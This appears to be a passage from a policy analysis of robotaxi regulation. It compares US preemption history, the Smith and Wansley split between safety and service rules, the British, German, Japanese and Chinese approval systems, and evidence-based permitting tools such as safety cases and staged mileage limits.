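Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed when Congress overrode state law on past technologies.

| Technology | What came first | What Congress did | What states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel | Fatal crashes between military and civilian planes flying under separate rules | Created a national agency in 1958; barred state rules on rates, routes and services in 1978 | Airport zoning |
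| Car emissions | California set limits, then New York and Pennsylvania considered their own | Authorized national limits in 1965; overrode state ones in 1967 | California could seek a waiver |
| Nutrition labels | Numerous states considered labeling bills in the late 1980s | Set national rules in 1990 | Power to enforce the rules, not to change them |
| Labels on genetically modified food | Vermont required them by a 2014 law | Replaced the law in 2016 with a far weaker national rule | No separate labeling rules |

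Congress usually acted after state laws had begun to conflict but before they were entrenched, and it rarely took over a whole field. It usually replaced the state rules it removed with a federal rule. The Supreme Court has made this replacement close to a constitutional requirement, because Congress can't order states not to legislate on a subject and must instead create a federal scheme that regulates private conduct.

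The carmakers' behavior helps explain the timing. They opposed California's emission limits, then argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only when other states began to consider limits of their own, because they could accept two standards but feared having to meet fifty. Driverless vehicles have probably reached the same point, since most states now have laws on them. But Congress has no national standard for how well they must drive that could replace those laws.

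This history is better evidence of how Congress overrides states than of whether it should, because most of the examples are technologies on which Congress eventually acted. Including insurance and professional licensing, which Congress mostly left to the states, would make the record look different.

Congress doesn't consistently override states sooner when the danger is greater. It centralized control of the skies after people had died in midair collisions. But it overrode Vermont's labeling law for genetically engineered food less than a month after the law took effect, although experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk. Companies were worried about similar bills in about half the states.

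Exceptions for individual states can also disappear. In 2025 Congress overturned the waiver for California's rule phasing out new gasoline cars, and in March 2026 the federal government sued to block the state's emissions rules. If a driverless car law let one state be stricter, that exception would face the same risk.

### Separating safety from service

Smith and Wansley divide regulation by subject rather than by territory. Safety regulation covers whether a car drives well enough, and service regulation covers traffic, competition, fares and emergencies. California's two agencies already split the work roughly this way.

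Smith, who also advises the state of California, and Wansley would keep safety checks before deployment but let any company that passes them enter the market and run as many cars as it likes. They fear that one company will otherwise dominate. By late 2025, Waymo already had 22% of app-based rides that began and ended in San Francisco. Competition could also improve safety, because companies develop separate systems, and if hackers grounded one fleet, another could still carry passengers.

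Their plan would control the side effects of open entry in other ways:

- Traffic: charge for road use, ideally for every vehicle and not just robotaxis, through congestion charges, tolls and market-rate parking.
- Competition: let riders cancel a subscription at any time for a partial refund, and require dominant companies to let other apps sell their rides.
- Fares: report every fare to a regulator, and charge everyone the same for the same trip under the same demand. Companies could not use a rider's past choices to set the price.
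- Emergencies: require the industry to keep enough cars for an evacuation, with public money for the extra ones, and hold drills to see whether the cars still work when roads and communications fail.

San Francisco's existing tax on rides shows the difficulty with traffic charges. The rate is 1.5% of the fare in an electric car and up to 3.25% for a solo ride in a gasoline car. The tax on a $20 ride in an electric robotaxi is 30 cents, which is unlikely to change anyone's plans. The tax also doesn't apply to private cars, so it slightly encourages people to drive themselves. Smith and Wansley would accept a charge on robotaxis alone as a last resort, partly because 92% of American households own a vehicle and would resist a charge on all cars.

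Open entry conflicts with fleet caps like Nevada's and the one proposed in Washington, D.C. Smith and Wansley make a good argument against using caps to control traffic, since a fee discourages empty trips more precisely and doesn't protect the first company to arrive from competition. Their argument is weaker against a temporary cap meant to limit the damage from an undiscovered fault. A legislature could allow any number of companies to enter and still require each fleet to grow in steps.

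Under this division, a national or state agency could judge the software once, while cities set curb rules and road charges. Some problems would still involve both levels of government. When Waymo's cars froze in the San Francisco blackout, they created a safety problem for an ambulance behind them and a service problem for their passengers. The drills that Smith and Wansley propose might have revealed this beforehand if both kinds of regulator had taken part.

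### How other countries divide the decision

Britain, Germany, Japan and China split the power to admit driverless vehicles in different ways.

| Country | National decision | Local decision | First service without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Passenger permit | Consent of each taxi licensing authority | None on public roads by early September 2026 |
| Germany | Approval of the vehicle | State approval of the operating area | Self-parking cars at a Stuttgart airport garage, approved in 2022 |
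| Japan | Approval of the vehicle | Permit from the prefecture's public safety commission | A seven-seat cart in the town of Eiheiji, 2023 |
| China | Guidance to cities | City permits for chosen zones | Paid robotaxis in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing, 2022 |

Local governments in Britain have a veto over driverless cars that American cities rarely have. Under section 85 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the national authority can't permit a service resembling a taxi or private hire car without the consent of every taxi licensing authority in the area the service would cover. *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the official guidance, says a service meets that description if a human-driven version would need a taxi or private hire license. Under the same guidance, services like buses can need the consent of the body that franchises local buses, while traffic authorities only have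 to be consulted. The act also treats an authority as having consented in some circumstances, which limits its power to block a service by staying silent.

The number of taxi consents a robotaxi company needs depends on how an area organizes its taxi licensing. Transport for London licenses taxis for the whole capital, so a company needs only one there. Greater Manchester's ten boroughs have traditionally licensed taxis separately. If each borough were 80% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance of all ten agreeing would be 11%. A company could leave out a borough that refused, but its riders couldn't travel there.

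The Department for Transport's *Government response* describes the permits as a legal route separate from ordinary taxi and bus licensing, and also open to trials of vehicles still in development. They became available on May 15, 2026, when the regulations took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert. Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first self-driving taxi service that September, according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more self-driving* (2026). But they used the older private hire licenses, which legally require a human in the car, and nobody had yet used the new route, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). Nordqvist's *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (2026) reports that Transport for London approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised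 trial.

The local veto probably doesn't explain the human driver, since Transport for London had a say under both routes. Wayve may have judged that its system wasn't ready to drive alone, or the companies may have preferred a familiar license to a scheme less than four months old.

Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves a vehicle for the whole country, and a state authority decides where it may operate. A company therefore doesn't have to prove to each of the sixteen states that the same brakes and sensors are safe. The first commercial approval was for Mercedes cars that park themselves in a single garage, at low speed and with no one inside. Projects that carried passengers on ordinary German roads in 2025 still had safety drivers.

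Japan began allowing Level 4 driverless services in April 2023. Prefectural commissions, which oversee the police, issue the permits and must consult the local mayor first. A cart service in the town of Eiheiji started that May on a path along a former railway, at no more than 12 kilometers an hour. A cart hit a parked bicycle in October, and the service stopped until the following March.

A regulator ranking settings by danger might well have chosen the garage and the cart first. But both countries lacked a domestic robotaxi company with Waymo's experience, so limited technology may explain their modest start just as well as the law does.

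China's cities moved first, and national ministries followed. The city of Beijing let companies charge for robotaxi rides in late 2021 with a staff member in the car. In August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing let the technology company Baidu charge for rides with no staff in the car, at first with a few cars in limited zones during the day. National guidance issued in December 2023 let one remote worker oversee up to three robotaxis if the city agreed. Wu (2025) finds that local governments have played a pivotal part in China's AI policy, although authority remains more centralized than in the United States. Chinese cities can experiment only while the national government tolerates it, whereas American states keep their power until federal law displaces it.

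Robotaxis opened early where one willing local government could decide, as in Arizona and Wuhan. They opened later and in easier settings in countries that required both local and national approval. This comparison rests on very few cases, and the companies differ as much as the laws. It still weakens the common excuse that snow justifies delay, since Smith and Wansley point out that Beijing has both robotaxis and snow.

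### Tying permission to evidence of safety

Any level of government can use design tools that make permission depend on evidence. Each has a known weakness.

Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Preparing one makes a company look for dangers before anyone is hurt. Smith and Wansley think regulators might have prevented the Uber death in Tempe if they had asked how the company kept its safety drivers attentive. Uber would have had to answer that question in a good safety case.

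A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed the plane was already safe. Having the regulator choose an outside reviewer would help, as would a duty to revise the case after every serious incident.

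Officials can approve mileage in stages and set the size of each stage by the severity of the harm. The 3/N bound on deaths works for any harm that hasn't happened in N miles. If officials will tolerate at most K expected harms in the next stage, that stage can cover up to KN/3 miles. If K is 3, perhaps for minor injuries, a company could double its total mileage at each stage and grow from 50,000 miles to 50 million in 10 stages. If K is 0.3, perhaps for deaths, it could add only a tenth at each stage, and the same growth would take 73 stages.

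This arithmetic assumes that the software doesn't change, but companies update it often, and Smith and Wansley note that a fix can introduce new errors. Sending a company back a stage after every update would give it a reason to delay repairs, but if updates never had that effect, its record would describe software it no longer uses. Passing every stage also doesn't prove that a company is honest. Cruise held all three of California's DMV permits before it misled regulators about one of its cars dragging a pedestrian.

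States can learn from a fault found in another state only if they get the details. NHTSA publishes crash reports from across the country, but it lets companies redact their accounts of what happened. California does not allow that in the reports it collects on test cars. Both systems rely on companies to report fully, and Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. It later paid a $1.5 million federal fine, which was small for a subsidiary of General Motors.

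Requiring companies to hand over complete video quickly would make such omissions harder. But the cameras also record passers-by who never agreed to it, so the law would have to limit how agencies, including the police, use the footage.

States could accept each other's permits for driving systems, as they already do with driver's licenses. The risk is that companies will apply wherever approval is easiest. European Union countries accept each other's approvals of new car models, and Volkswagen sold diesel cars across the union with national approvals even though the cars cheated on emissions tests. The EU later gave the European Commission the power to test cars and order recalls.

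Suppose each of fifty states independently has a 0.8% chance of approving an unsafe system. The chance that at least one approves it is 33%, and if every state had to recognize the others' approvals, the system would then be allowed in all fifty. If recognition required approvals from two states, the chance would fall to 6%. A good system with a 12.5% chance of approval in each state would still have a 99% chance of getting two approvals. Requiring a second approval would help less if the second state copied the first.

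The law also limits how states can recognize each other's permits. In *Great A&P Tea Co. v. Cottrell* (1976), one of the cases in the Cato essay, the Supreme Court struck down a Mississippi rule that barred another state's milk unless that state accepted Mississippi's. A state would be legally safer accepting any permit that meets stated safety conditions than requiring the other state to accept its permits in return.

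**Preemption that waits for a national standard** would close the gap in the January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, but the standard may never arrive. NHTSA said years ago that it planned to regulate driving systems mainly through recalls, and writing rules is generally its slowest method. A weak standard could also arrive quickly, because companies would have a strong reason to press for one. A much weaker federal rule displaced Vermont's labeling law.

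Congress could reduce that danger by requiring in the statute that the standard include tests for work zones, stopped school buses and emergency scenes. It could also let states enforce the federal standard, as the nutrition labeling law does. A state could then act against a dangerous fleet without waiting for the federal government.
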